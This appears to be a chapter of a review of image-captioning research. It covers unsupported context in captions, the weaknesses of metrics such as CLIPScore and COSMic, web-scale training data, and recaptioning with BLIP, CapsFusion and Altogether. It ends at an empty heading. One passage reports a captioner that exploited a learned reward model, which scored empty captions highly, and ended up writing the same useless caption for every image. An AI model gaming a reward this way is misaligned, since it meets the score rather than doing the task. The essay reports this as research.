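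The metric did only slightly better than chance on news photographs, and its most common failures involved claims that nobody could verify from the image. For a photograph of a room, it chose "The dining room at Elle Decor" over a caption that mentioned the Junior League of New York, whose house tour was the reason for the picture. METEOR agreed with people 93% of the time on this test. That result is less impressive than it sounds because the raters had seen the newspaper's own caption and chose whichever machine caption was closer to it, which is roughly what METEOR measures.

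The last row of the table shows the most direct test. Zur, Kreiss and colleagues (2024), in *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions*, used the Concadia dataset, which pairs each image with a description meant to replace the image and a caption meant to add to it. One description reads "a block of flats behind a set of high security gates". The matching caption places the flats in Chelsea and says they served as the exterior of a character's home. CLIP scored the description higher than the caption in 49.4% of cases, about the rate expected by chance.

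So CLIP scored descriptions and added context about equally, rather than favouring the context as the argument about web text might predict. This is still a serious fault in a score meant to detect unsupported claims. The captions in Concadia were also written by people and presumably mostly true, so a model's invented context might score lower, particularly if it names a famous person CLIP can recognise. Zur and colleagues then trained CLIP on the dataset until it gave descriptions the higher score in nearly 90% of cases, and its scores also agreed better with the ratings of blind and low-vision readers. Training can therefore reduce the fault, although a network may learn to recognise the wording of descriptions rather than whether they match the image.

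The game that Dessì and colleagues used is evidence in CLIP's favour. They rewarded captions that helped CLIP pick the right image out of 100, and the captions became more descriptive. Picking the right image depends on details that the other images lack, and these are often visible. A plain similarity score worked less well as the reward, so the benefit seems to come partly from the game and not just from CLIP.

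CLIP can also score a likely claim higher than one the picture plainly supports. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) scored pairs of captions that differed only in whether they called somebody a man or a woman. For 55% of the professions, activities and objects they tested, CLIPScore was significantly more accurate for one gender than for the other. When they used CLIPScore as a reward to train a captioner, the average score rose from 69.7 to 72.7, but gender errors also rose, from 6.3% to 6.8%. The increase in errors is small, and they are not context hallucinations, because gender expression is usually visible. But if associations can outweigh visible evidence, they could affect scores more when there is no visible evidence.

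CLIP has a stronger bias towards captions that repeat words printed in the image, another habit of web authors. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that such captions dominated the 5% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity in a large web dataset, and that training on them produces the bias. A caption can therefore score well by copying a slogan from a poster.

Newer scores of this type have related weaknesses. Ahmadi (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested CLIPScore and two others and found all three sensitive to errors about what is in the image but much less sensitive to captions that describe something implausible. These scores are useful for catching mentions of objects that aren't in the image, but a high score is weak evidence that the rest of the caption is supported.

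### Scoring opinions

Somebody could look up the facts about an image's context, but no fact establishes whether a suit is stylish, so researchers have no correct label to score that caption against. This problem arose when Hessel and colleagues compared automatic scores with people's choices between two machine-written personality comments. BLEU-4, CIDEr and SPICE matched people's choices 51% to 53% of the time. CLIPScore matched them 57% of the time, no better than always choosing the longer comment.

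İnan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by scoring a caption according to its purpose. Their metric, COSMic, takes as input the image, the generated caption, a reference caption, and a coherence label for each caption. For training data, they used the controllable captioner from *Clue* to write four captions for each of 1,000 web images, one for each relation a user could request. Two linguists labelled each caption, then rated its quality from 1 to 5 given that label, and COSMic was trained to predict these ratings.

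For the test, the linguists wrote plain descriptions of Open Images photographs to serve as references, and rated captions from eight systems for 50 of the photographs. The researchers then compared each metric's ranking of the systems with the ranking from the human ratings, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if every pair of systems is in the same order and −1 if every pair is reversed.

| Metric | Correlation with human ranking |
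|---|---|
| CIDEr | −0.571 |
| METEOR | 0.036 |
| BERTScore (compares meanings of words) | 0.445 |
| COSMic, best version | 0.764 |

CIDEr mostly ranked the worse system higher, though its scores were so close to zero that the differences between them were largely noise. COSMic's result is less impressive than it looks, because the eight systems were two captioners, each with four possible requests. People liked Visible captions best, followed by Meta, Story and Subjective, and the ratings used for training had the same order. Ranking the eight systems by the requested label alone gives a correlation of about 0.75.

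The researchers' own experiments point the same way. A simpler version of COSMic had a correlation of 0.667, which fell only to 0.546 without the image but to −0.222 without the coherence labels. Since this version did almost as well without the image, it is unlikely to be measuring whether the image supports the caption.

COSMic was not really designed to catch these errors. In the paper's leading example, a model captioned a photograph of pink flowers "first flower of the year". The caption shares only the word "of" with the reference, "close-up of pink flowers", and CIDEr gave it zero. COSMic gave it 0.653, which İnan and colleagues present as an improvement because the caption is a potentially successful Story. It might be one if a gardener had written it, but a model has no way to determine which flower came first. Zero was arguably the better score here, even though CIDEr based it on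 word overlap and not on whether the claim was supported.

They also treated the linguists' low ratings for Subjective captions as a bias, and corrected for it by adding mismatched captions with a score of zero to the training data. This brought the averages for the four labels closer together. The correction makes sense for a metric that shouldn't penalize whatever kind of caption the user wants, but it weakens a useful signal for detecting hallucination.

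### What agreement between annotators solves

Trained annotators can consistently identify opinions and background claims in captions. The two linguists who labelled captions for COSMic agreed with a kappa of 0.89, higher than the 0.81 in *Clue*. The training probably matters, since crowd workers had struggled with the task.

For opinions, this agreement solves most of the detection problem. An opinion generated by a captioning model doesn't express anyone's view, so once annotators have recognised "this is stylish" as an opinion, they can count the caption, or developers can remove it, without deciding whether the suit is stylish. But agreement doesn't provide a standard for scoring one opinion as better than another. İnan and colleagues acknowledge that their metric relies on averages across people, and that judgments of taste can carry social hierarchies. A high average would show that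 the raters shared the opinion, but the captioner could still have no grounds for it.

Agreement between annotators doesn't show that a caption is accurate. Two linguists can agree perfectly that "the new manager of the team" gives background information without either knowing who the man is. Their labels show which claims need checking, but someone still has to compare each claim with the picture and decide whether the picture supports it.

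## Training on larger and noisier web data, 2019–2022

While automatic scores and raters were missing unsupported context, the datasets from which models learned to add it kept growing. Researchers had begun pretraining models on the web text in Conceptual Captions, then training them further (fine-tuning them) on a smaller crowd-written set such as COCO. Models learn to write plain descriptions during fine-tuning, so they mainly need the web text to learn what things look like and what people call them. Unsupported claims in the web text therefore seemed to matter less, and researchers began to accept noisier text to get more of it.

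### From 3 million to 200 million alt-texts

Changpinyo and colleagues built Conceptual 12M (CC12M) by loosening the filters behind the 2018 dataset, now usually called CC3M. They still required an alt-text to share a word with the image's predicted labels. But they accepted texts of up to 256 words, dropped the rules about prepositions and capital letters, and kept dates and place names as they were. They replaced only people's names, using the placeholder PERSON to protect privacy. This affected about a quarter of the texts. CC12M contains 12.4 million image-text pairs, and its texts average 20 words, twice the length of CC3M's captions.

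Two annotators scored 100 of the pairs from 1 to 5 for how well the text fitted the image, and 76.6% got a 4 or 5. Changpinyo and colleagues compare this with the 90.3% reported for CC3M, but that figure came from a yes-or-no question about some 4,000 captions. A sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about eight points. Quality probably fell, but the size of the drop is uncertain.

The looser rules brought back much of the context that hypernymization had removed. "Zanzibar" appears 1,138 times in CC12M and never in CC3M, and words such as "toronto" and "2019" became common. One alt-text describes PERSON as the first US president to attend a tournament at a particular sumo arena. A model trained on such text can still attach the wrong office or arena to a stranger, though it cannot attach the wrong name because PERSON replaces names in the text.

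The main test was nocaps, a set of photographs from Open Images that includes nearly 400 types of object missing from COCO. The table gives CIDEr scores, multiplied by 100.

| Training | Photographs with only COCO objects | Photographs with only new objects | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO only | 72.8 | 34.1 | 54.7 |
| CC3M only | 29.2 | 37.3 | 29.7 |
| CC12M only | 20.7 | 41.6 | 27.1 |
| CC3M, then COCO | 81.8 | 65.3 | 73.2 |
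| CC12M, then COCO | 88.3 | 91.3 | 87.4 |

Without fine-tuning, CC12M, the noisier dataset, gave a slightly lower overall score. With fine-tuning, it did far better, especially on new objects. Changpinyo and colleagues suggest that scale might also reduce hallucination, and give the example of a model that guesses "microphone" because its training data contained no bagpipes, but they did not count such errors.

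Hu, Gan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Vision-Language Pre-training for Image Captioning*, collected about 200 million alt-texts to train a captioner called LEMON. Their filters removed small or elongated images, texts with very rare words, and stock phrases such as "3D illustration". No filter compared the text with the picture. The researchers also replaced the names of both people and places with placeholders.

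A medium-sized LEMON model had a CIDEr score of 79.0 on nocaps after training on COCO alone, 100.4 with CC12M added and 106.8 with the 200 million texts. The largest model reached 117.3. When Hu and colleagues cut their own data to 12 million pairs, the results were within 0.3 points of those from CC12M, so skipping the image-text filter seems to have made almost no difference to the score. But CIDEr is a poor measure of caption quality at this level, since the largest model scored 114.3 on the nocaps test set and captions written by people scored only 85.3.

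The training task also mattered more for web text than for crowd-written text. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary next-word prediction with filling in randomly hidden words. Filling in hidden words raised CIDEr from 96.1 to 104.4 for models trained and tested on CC3M, but only from 119.2 to 119.9 on COCO. They suspect that models overfit noisy captions more easily when trained on next-word prediction.

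### Choosing sources instead of filtering

In *RedCaps* (2021), Desai, Kaul and colleagues argued that the quality of a caption depends on where it comes from and why someone wrote it. They chose 350 communities on the discussion site Reddit where people mostly post photographs with descriptive titles, and collected 12 million image-title pairs with little filtering of the text. They avoided communities devoted to pictures of people and removed images in which a program detected a face. The dataset therefore contains few images from which a model could learn to guess people's jobs from their clothes.

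The captions in RedCaps come from Reddit, where people write about their own lives. "This is my" and "one of my" are among the dataset's most common phrases, and one title reads "my mom tied this mouse". A captioner trained on RedCaps learned to write the same way and captioned one picture "i made a bed for my pug". No photograph could support that claim, because the model does not own a pug and did not make a bed.

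The captioner also received the name of a community as input, much as the captioner in *Clue* received a coherence relation. For the same photograph, it generated "sunset in venice, italy" when given a landscape community, "a cold beer on the beach" for a food community, and "shot from a beach house!" for a general one. The choice of community therefore determined whether the caption named a city.

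Desai and colleagues showed crowd workers 1,000 images, each with one caption from a RedCaps model and one from a CC3M model. They told the workers that a person had written one of the two and asked which. Workers chose the RedCaps caption for 63.3% of images. When the alternative was a real Reddit title, they chose the model's caption for 41.6% of images.

These results show that the captions sound human, not that they are accurate. Desai and colleagues report that workers liked wit and specific details, as in "a building in singapore". People who post a photograph usually know where they took it, so naming a city makes a caption more convincing whether or not the image supports it. However, workers rejected some captions with obvious mistakes about common objects, such as a false mention of pizza.

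### Learning from ratings of earlier captions

Other researchers kept the noisy text and changed how models learned from it. *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues, 2019) used about 130,000 rated captions from the Caption-Quality dataset. These include bad captions that earlier models had been likely to write, whereas ordinary training only shows a model texts to imitate.

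They first trained a captioner on CC3M as usual, then continued with a mixture of CC3M and rated captions. For a caption $c$ of image $I$ with rating $r$, the update to the model's weights follows

$$\frac{p_\theta(c \mid I)}{q(c \mid I)} \, (r - b) \, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(c \mid I)$$

The last factor is the direction that makes the caption more probable. Because $b$ is the average rating in the dataset, captions rated above average become more probable and those rated below average become less probable. The fraction divides the model's probability for the caption, $p_\theta$, by the probability $q$ of drawing it during training, which gives more weight to captions the model is likely to write.

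Sharma and colleagues used only real ratings because predicted ratings failed. They trained a second network to predict ratings for any caption, but it gave scores above 0.9 to an empty string and to a single full stop. When the predicted ratings had a large influence on training, the captioner ended up generating the same useless caption for every image.

With real ratings, the share of "good" judgments from a new group of raters rose from 66.2% to 68.4%, a small gain but larger than the margin of error. Adding only the highly rated captions to the ordinary training data made no clear difference, which suggests that most of the gain came from the low ratings. In side-by-side comparisons, raters also found fewer mistakes in the new captions, with an average advantage of 0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1.

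Some of the changes removed opinions and unsupported details. "This is one of the most beautiful flowers in the world" became "a close up of the flowers", and "runners in the half marathon" became "person running in a race". However, the method can only discourage what raters notice. If they accept a plausible guess about someone's job, training will make such guesses more common.

### Choosing the content words first

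Chandu, Sharma and colleagues (2020) split captioning into two steps in *Denoising Large-Scale Image Captioning from Alt-text Data using Content Selection Models*. The first model takes the image and predicts a "skeleton", a short list of nouns and verbs in their basic forms. The second model generates the sentence from the image and the skeleton. To get skeletons for training, a program extracted the nouns and verbs from CC3M's captions and discarded words that occurred fewer than 50 times.

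The skeleton was meant to keep the content of a caption and leave out the noise. For one image, the ordinary captioner mentioned posters and a wedding that were not in the image, while the skeleton model predicted "collection" and "book" and produced a relevant caption.

Raters compared captions for 1,000 photographs and preferred the skeleton model's caption for 39.3% and the ordinary model's for 28.3%. CIDEr scores were nearly the same, at 0.99 and 1.00. Using a complete first-draft caption as the skeleton did not help, so the benefit seems to come from reducing the caption to its content words.

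Chandu and colleagues then trained a classifier on the labels from *Clue* to find out which kinds of caption the two models wrote:

| Relation | Ordinary model | Skeleton model |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | 605 | 640 |
| Meta | 245 | 226 |
| Story | 129 | 108 |

The shift towards Visible captions is in the right direction but small, and the original classifier for these labels was often wrong. Chandu and colleagues credit it for the better ratings, but their figures make this doubtful. The skeleton model's advantage was about as large for images where the ordinary caption was already Visible (10.9 points) as for images where it was Story (10.1 points).

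A skeleton can include context that the image doesn't support. The paper's example of a noisy web caption is "house for sale", where "front view of a house" would describe the picture. But "sale" is a noun, as are "manager", "premiere" and "wedding", so they can all enter a skeleton. The minimum of 50 occurrences removes typing errors and rare words but keeps the claims that web authors make most often. The skeleton leaves out adjectives such as "beautiful", but the second model can add them back.

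Users can edit the skeleton before the model writes the caption. When Chandu and colleagues replaced "man" with "person" in the skeletons, the number of captions containing "man" fell from 13 to 7. A user who knew that "wedding" was wrong could presumably delete it in the same way.

### Filtering with CLIP and the data it discards

CLIP made it possible to estimate how well a text matched its image without human raters. The creators of LAION-400M, a large open dataset, discarded every image-text pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, a threshold they chose after human evaluation. This filter removes many unrelated texts, but also some informative ones that score low.

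Kang, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning*, trained captioners on CC3M filtered by image-text similarity, with thresholds from 0.1 to 0.35, and got the best results at 0.3. At 0.35, the remaining texts matched their images better, but hardly any were left.

Their alternative was to keep all the data and tell the model how well each text matches. The method has three steps:

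1. CLIP computes a similarity for every image-text pair, and a program sorts the pairs into eight levels of equal width. In CC3M the similarities run from −0.04 to 0.48, with an average of 0.24. If the levels divide that range evenly, each covers about 0.065, and level 7 starts at about 0.35.
2. During training, the captioner receives the image and the level $z$ of the text it has to predict. The program turns the level into a list of numbers that the model learns, and attaches it to the encoded image.
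3. To caption a new image, the user asks for a high level.

In the notation used earlier, the loss for a caption is

$$-\log p(S \mid I, z) = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, z, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

The captioner in *Clue* worked the same way, but used a label for the text's purpose instead of a measure of how well the text matched the image. The advantage over filtering is that all levels share one network, so the model can still learn what a word refers to from a low-scoring text without imitating that kind of text when the user asks for a better match.

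The levels have a clear effect on the captions. For a photograph of cattle, the model wrote:

| Level requested | Caption |
|---|---|
| 2 | "Person, click for a larger version" |
| 3 | "Person and I had a lot of fun." |
| 4 | "Cows grazing in a meadow" |
| 6 | "Cattle graze in a pasture" |
| 7 | "Cattle graze in a pasture with storm cloud overhead." |

Kang and colleagues describe their method as asking for the top level of match, but their main results come from level 7. Level 8 scored worse, probably because too few training pairs reached it. They compared the method with three others on COCO's test photographs, without any training on COCO:

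| Training on CC3M | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 47.6 | 62.9 |
| Texts with higher similarity count for more | 50.9 | 63.9 |
| Texts below 0.3 removed | 54.7 | 64.8 |
| Noise-aware, level 7 | 62.0 | 66.7 |
| Noise-aware, level 8 | 53.5 | 64.9 |

An imitation of BLIP, a system that replaces poorly matching web text with machine-written captions, scored 55.1 on CIDEr. The noise-aware model kept its lead over plain training and filtering when Kang and colleagues increased the training data to 125 million pairs from another web dataset. After fine-tuning on COCO, its lead over the filtered model shrank, with scores of 129.1 and 126.1.

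The CLIPScore results are weaker evidence, because the same version of CLIP assigned the levels and then graded the captions. The same problem affects a test in which CLIP matched captions to photographs. It ranked the right photograph first for 40.0% of the noise-aware captions and 34.6% of the human-written ones. The CIDEr gain is more convincing, since people wrote the COCO references without using CLIP.

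### What the memorization test measured

To see how the method dealt with bad captions, Kang and colleagues trained the models for longer, until they had largely memorized CC3M. They then counted how often a model reproduced an image's exact training caption, both for badly matched pairs (similarity below 0.15) and for well-matched pairs (similarity above 0.35).

| Model | Badly matched captions reproduced | Well-matched captions reproduced |
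|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5,350 | 8,092 |
| Noise-aware, level 3 | 10,527 | 225 |
| Noise-aware, level 7 | 47 | 10,562 |

The number of bad captions reproduced fell from 5,350 with the plain model to 47. But the same network reproduced 10,527 of them when asked for level 3, about twice as many as the plain model, because it had learned them thoroughly and associated them with that level. This method works well as long as CLIP gives the unwanted text a low score.

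CLIP usually gives low scores to text that has nothing to do with the picture, such as "click for a larger version", but it is less reliable for unsupported context. In the test by Zur and colleagues, CLIP scored plain descriptions above captions with added context in only about half of cases. A request for level 7 may therefore let many such claims through. For a photograph of a restaurant, the model at level 7 wrote that the restaurant "is a nod to the late 19th century", a claim about the designer's intent. At level 4, it called the restaurant "a popular place to eat", which the picture may not support either.

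Kang and colleagues did not measure any hallucination rate. The higher CIDEr scores probably reflect fewer irrelevant captions, and perhaps fewer context claims, since COCO's references contain few such claims. They could also reflect a style closer to COCO's. Counting absent objects and unsupported claims at each level would have distinguished these explanations.

### Absent objects after pretraining

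In *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured object hallucination by applying CHAIR to several pretrained models, all fine-tuned on COCO. They also adapted CHAIR to the nocaps photographs of objects missing from COCO, using a list of 139 object types. The table gives the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image. Where there are two figures, the second is for a version of the model trained further to maximize CIDEr.

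| Model | Image-text pairs in pretraining | COCO photographs | Photographs of new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinVL Base | 6.5 million | 10.0% → 10.9% | 21.2% → 32.1% |
| OFA Large | 21 million | 8.9% → 8.1% | 10.2% → 12.4% |
| BLIP Large | 129 million | 8.8% | 10.5% |

On COCO, all of these rates are worse than the best from 2018, when Neural Baby Talk named an absent object in 7.4% of its captions. Training for CIDEr still tended to increase hallucination, as Rohrbach and colleagues had found. The increase was largest for VinVL on new objects, where its CIDEr score rose from 83.1 to 87.5 but nearly a third of its captions then named an absent object. The models with more pretraining data did much better on new objects, but they also differed in design, so the comparison cannot show that the data was responsible.

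Dai and colleagues therefore built their own captioner and changed one part at a time, starting with the image encoder. Encoders that divide the picture into small square patches generally did best. With 32-by-32-pixel patches, 17.9% of captions for COCO photographs named an absent object. This fell to 14.7% with 16-by-16-pixel patches and a network of about the same size. Encoders that pass on only the regions found by an object detector did reasonably well on COCO but badly on new objects, perhaps because the decoder never receives the parts of the picture that the detector missed.

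They then kept the best encoder and varied the pretraining:

| Pretraining before COCO | Absent object, COCO photographs | Absent object, new objects | CIDEr, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 33.5% | 59.8 |
| CC3M, matching images with texts | 11.7% | 33.8% | 59.9 |
| CC3M, writing captions | 10.9% | 14.5% | 92.1 |
| CC3M, writing captions and filling in objects | 9.0% | 13.1% | 94.0 |
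| Visual Genome, writing captions | 9.8% | 13.9% | 62.8 |

Training a model to match images with whole texts, as CLIP does, made almost no difference. Dai and colleagues suggest that this teaches the model about the picture in general but not which word goes with which part of it. Their own method, ObjMLM, hides the object words in a caption and has the model fill them in from the image and the rest of the text. On COCO, it reduced the share of captions with an absent object from 10.9% to 9.0%, a relative reduction of 17.4%. The reduction for new objects was about 10%. Hiding words at random gave a reduction of only 1.7%.

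Part of this gain may be specific to the test, because ObjMLM hides the words on the COCO and nocaps object lists, and CHAIR checks captions for objects from those same lists. Testing for objects on neither list would show whether the model also invents fewer of those.

### How far the 2018 claim held

These experiments partly support the 2018 claim that web data reduces object hallucination. On unfamiliar photographs, pretraining on CC3M's captions cut the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 33.5% to 14.5%. This is much better evidence than the four pictures in the original paper. On COCO photographs, the improvement was less than one percentage point.

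Visual Genome, a much smaller dataset in which crowd workers described individual parts of each photograph, also helped. It gave a similar result to web text for new objects and a better one on COCO. Dai and colleagues note that the model trained on it also mentioned fewer objects, by about a quarter of an object per caption on nocaps. This cannot explain most of the improvement, since the share of mentioned objects that were absent also fell, from 24.2% to 9.0%, compared with 8.3% for CC3M. Web data had a clearer advantage in similarity to the human references, with a CIDEr score of 92.1 against 62.8 for Visual Genome.

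Pretraining on web captions may reduce hallucination by showing the decoder more words paired with pictures. This could help even if objects were as strongly correlated in web images as in COCO, whereas the explanation proposed in 2018 depends on those correlations being weaker. Every model in the table used CLIP's image encoder, which had already learned from 400 million web pairs, yet the model without further pretraining named something absent in a third of its captions for unfamiliar photographs. Its decoder was a version of BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of text, so it probably knew the right words. But it had learned to describe pictures only from COCO's captions, and may have fallen back on the nearest word it had seen used for a picture, like the model that wrote "microphone" for bagpipes.

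The 2018 claim was about captioners trained on web text alone, whereas Dai and colleagues fine-tuned all of theirs on COCO. Fine-tuning probably suppresses much unsupported context, because COCO's caption writers were instructed to leave it out. However, Dai and colleagues counted only objects that were mentioned in a caption but absent from the image, and explicitly left other kinds of hallucination to later work.

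## Replacing web text with machine-written captions, 2022–2026

Kang and colleagues kept badly matched web text in the training data and gave the captioner a measure of how badly each text matched its image. A more popular approach is recaptioning, in which one model writes new captions for web images and another model trains on them. The new captions usually describe the image better than web text, but they also contain mistakes. A recaptioning model that is given the alt-text may repeat, in better prose, context that the image doesn't support.

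### BLIP's captioner and filter

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, developed an influential version of this method at the software company Salesforce. It has five steps:

1. A model pretrains on 14 million images, mostly with web text from CC3M, CC12M and a similar dataset.
2. The researchers fine-tune two copies of it on COCO. One copy, the captioner, learns to write captions like COCO's. The other, the filter, learns to decide whether a text belongs to an image.
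3. The captioner writes one new caption for each web image.
4. The filter checks both the web text and the new caption, and discards either if it does not seem to match.
5. A new model pretrains on the surviving pairs and the human-written captions.

The table gives the new model's CIDEr scores, multiplied by 100, on COCO and on nocaps, the test with unfamiliar objects.

| Web text | Images | COCO | nocaps |
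|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 14 million | 127.8 | 102.2 |
| captioner and filter | 14 million | 129.7 | 105.1 |
| unchanged | 129 million | 130.1 | 105.4 |
| captioner and filter | 129 million | 131.4 | 106.3 |
| larger captioner and filter | 129 million | 133.3 | 109.6 |

Using only the captioner or only the filter gave smaller gains than using both. Improving the text for 14 million images helped almost as much as adding 115 million images with unimproved text. The gains were modest, though. Training on COCO-style captions should also help on a test with COCO-style references, whether or not the captions are more accurate.

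The final model did slightly better when the captioner made more errors. When the captioner used beam search, the filter rejected 19% of the new captions, and the final model scored 128.9 on COCO. When the captioner instead picked each word at random from the likely ones, the filter rejected 25%, but the final model scored 129.7. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that the random captions were more varied and gave the model more to learn.

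In another test, the captioner and filter shared weights. The filter then rejected only 8% of captions, and the final model's COCO score fell to 129.0. Sharing weights probably made the filter more likely to miss the captioner's errors. The same problem could affect any system in which a model checks its own captions.

### COCO's habits in web data

Li, Li and colleagues print three web texts beside the captions that replaced or joined them:

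| Web text | Machine caption |
|---|---|
| "from bridge near my house" | "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset" |
| "in front of a house door in Reichenfels, Austria" | "a potted plant sitting on top of a pile of rocks" |
| "the current castle was built in 1180, replacing a 9th century wooden castle" | "a large building with a lot of windows on it" |

The first machine caption is a clear improvement, since no picture can show whose house is near the bridge. The second uses "sitting on top of", a COCO phrase that captions in 2018 often followed with a table that wasn't in the picture. The third leaves out a date that the picture doesn't show, but it also leaves out the castle, which many people would recognise.

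Recaptioning therefore extends the captioning habits of COCO's crowd workers to pictures unlike those in COCO. The filter does not correct for this, because it was also trained on COCO to judge whether a caption matches an image. That training included few of the claims about jobs, dates and events that web authors make.

### What short machine captions leave out

By 2023, the LAION-COCO dataset contained BLIP captions for 600 million web images. In *CapsFusion*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023) argued that such captions had lost too much detail. For example, the machine caption for one photograph is "Two birds sitting on a tree branch," while the web text describes a male Northern Cardinal feeding a fledgling.

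The table gives COCO CIDEr scores for vision-language models trained on the same images with different texts, including a merged version of the web and machine captions. None of the models was fine-tuned on COCO.

| Training text | 10 million pairs | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 75.1 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| BLIP captions | 102.5 | 100.9 | 96.9 |
| Merged captions | 107.7 | 112.4 | 115.7 |

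More web text kept improving the model, while the benefit of BLIP captions peaked at about 30 million pairs and then declined. Yu, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the captions' lack of variety. Ten million BLIP captions contained about 10 million different three-word sequences, compared with about 55 million for the same amount of web text. The researchers blame the captioner's training data, including CC3M captions in which Sharma and colleagues had replaced names with general classes so that models would not guess the names. Five years later, Yu, Sun and colleagues counted this replacement as a loss of knowledge.

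Some of the information lost by replacing web text with BLIP captions was visible in the images. On SEED-Bench, a multiple-choice test about images, the model trained on web text answered 48.7% of questions correctly, and the one trained on BLIP captions answered 43.2%. The gap was widest on questions about reading text in the picture, where the models scored 34.1% and 12.9%. The model trained on merged captions scored 49.8% overall but only 20.0% on reading text.

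The evidence about information not visible in the image is weaker. In selected examples, models trained on web or merged text named celebrities, artworks and the places where events happened, while the model trained on BLIP captions used generic words. Yu, Sun and colleagues do not report how often the models that gave names got them wrong. Specific names alone are weak evidence of "world knowledge", since the 2018 captioner also produced them and misidentified Jimmy Barnes as Justin Bieber.

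### Rewriting and merging captions without the image

LaCLIP, another method from 2023, has a language model rewrite the alt-text to vary its wording. The language model cannot see the image, so it has to invent any detail it adds. In one example from Yu, Sun and colleagues, the alt-text "Wedding Day Blackboard" belonged to a picture of a sign asking guests for advice and wishes, but the rewrite described a romantic, vintage-style photo of two people with a chalkboard in the background. Another rewrite turned a headline about a trailer for the game Minecraft into a complaint about how much digging the game involves.

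A model trained on 10 million rewrites of this kind scored 71.6 on COCO, below the 75.1 for a model trained on the original web text. The comparison is a little unfair to LaCLIP because it was meant for training networks like CLIP, which do not write captions and benefit from varied wording.

CapsFusion reduces the language model's need to invent details by giving it two texts, the alt-text and a BLIP caption. According to the instructions, the alt-text has real-world details but poor grammar, and the BLIP caption is well written but may be wrong. ChatGPT merged a million pairs this way. A smaller model trained on the results then produced 120 million merged captions.

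But this model has no access to the image either. If the alt-text is "the new general manager" and BLIP's caption is "a man in a suit", the instructions favour a caption that includes both. When the two texts conflict, the model cannot determine which is right.

In *BLIP3-KALE*, Awadalla, Xue and colleagues (2024) used a similar process to make 218 million captions averaging 67 words, three times the length of CapsFusion's. One model described each image in detail, and a language model added information from the alt-text. After 100 million captions, they trained a smaller model to do both steps at once. Although this model receives the image as input, it was trained on captions finalized by a language model that had only text.

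They then compared models trained on different captions by their average score on ten benchmarks:

| Training captions | Average score |
|---|---|
| KALE (detailed descriptions plus alt-text information) | 51.96 |
| Detailed descriptions only | 51.73 |
| CapsFusion | 50.88 |
| Web text | 49.86 |
| LAION-COCO (BLIP) | 47.03 |

These results support CapsFusion's criticism of BLIP captions, which did worse than web text. They give less support to its remedy, because detailed descriptions beat web text without the alt-text information, and adding that information raised the average by only 0.23 points. The benchmarks mostly test reading, charts, science questions and visible content, so they may not measure whether a model knows names. Even so, BLIP's captions seem to have done badly largely because they were short.

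Merging also introduced errors. One KALE caption, for a job advertisement from the bank Crédit Agricole, refers to "Sentence 1" and "Sentence 2", words that leaked from the language model's instructions. It also expands VIE, almost certainly the French scheme that places young people with companies abroad, as "Venture in Ireland". Awadalla and colleagues removed sentences containing words such as "real-world". This filter would catch many of the leaks but not a false explanation in ordinary English. They acknowledge that the data still contains hallucinations, especially for images with a lot of text.

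### Correcting alt-text with the image in view

*Altogether* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection to merging, that a language model that isn't given the image may keep information the image does not show. The Meta team's alternative is based on the idea that whoever posted a picture probably knows most about it. For example, the poster knows that the animal is an iguana, while an annotator might write only "lizard".

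Annotators received each image with its alt-text, removed whatever was not in the picture and added what was missing. The result then went through another round of revision. For 23,000 images, the average text grew from 13 words to 83. The researchers then trained a captioner on these texts. It takes the image and its alt-text as input, but the alt-text was sometimes left blank during training so that the captioner could also work without it.

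They tested it on 500 images from Wikipedia:

| Alt-text given to the captioner | CIDEr | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|
| the image's own | 55.6 | 33.3 |
| none | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| taken from a random image | 24.5 | 29.4 |

The right alt-text raised CIDEr partly because annotators had written the references by editing that same alt-text. The bottom row is more informative, because CLIP similarity fell to about the level of the uncorrected web text (29.3) when the alt-text was wrong. The captioner must therefore sometimes have repeated errors from the alt-text. In a few printed examples it ignored them, and it described a mushroom correctly even when the researchers supplied "a cat" as the alt-text.

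Some of the same examples show a drawback of training on expert names. When the alt-text was "great gray owl, Strix nebulosa", the captioner used that name, but without alt-text it called the same bird a Northern Saw-whet Owl, a far smaller species, and added a Latin name that belongs to neither. It identified another mushroom as *Gyromitra* when the alt-text included that name, and otherwise as *Fusarium*, a genus of moulds. The captioner had learned to name species in its captions, and it did so even when it could not identify them.

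### Names as noise and names as information

The argument for removing names and places from training captions is that a captioner learns to guess them when it receives only the picture. By this argument, BLIP was right to replace the castle's date with a mention of windows, and the duller caption is acceptable because the picture supports it.

One argument for keeping the names in web text is that many of them describe something visible. A Northern Cardinal looks different from other birds, and a model can learn to recognise one if its training captions identify it. COCO's workers mostly could not identify the species, so a captioner trained on their text will write "bird". If recaptioning removes the word "cardinal" from every web caption, no model trained on the new captions can learn the word from them.

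Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of names. A species or a famous building can be recognised from its appearance, while a general manager cannot. The recaptioning methods above mostly don't make this distinction. BLIP's filter keeps or discards each text as a whole, and CapsFusion prompts its language model to keep real-world details of every kind.

The captioner in *Altogether* receives the alt-text, so "great gray owl" comes from a source. A model later trained on its captions will often receive only the image. For that second model, a town or job title in the caption is as unsupported as it was in the original web text, and training rewards guessing just as much. A caption can therefore be true and supported by the alt-text and still teach the second model to guess.

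### Counting the errors

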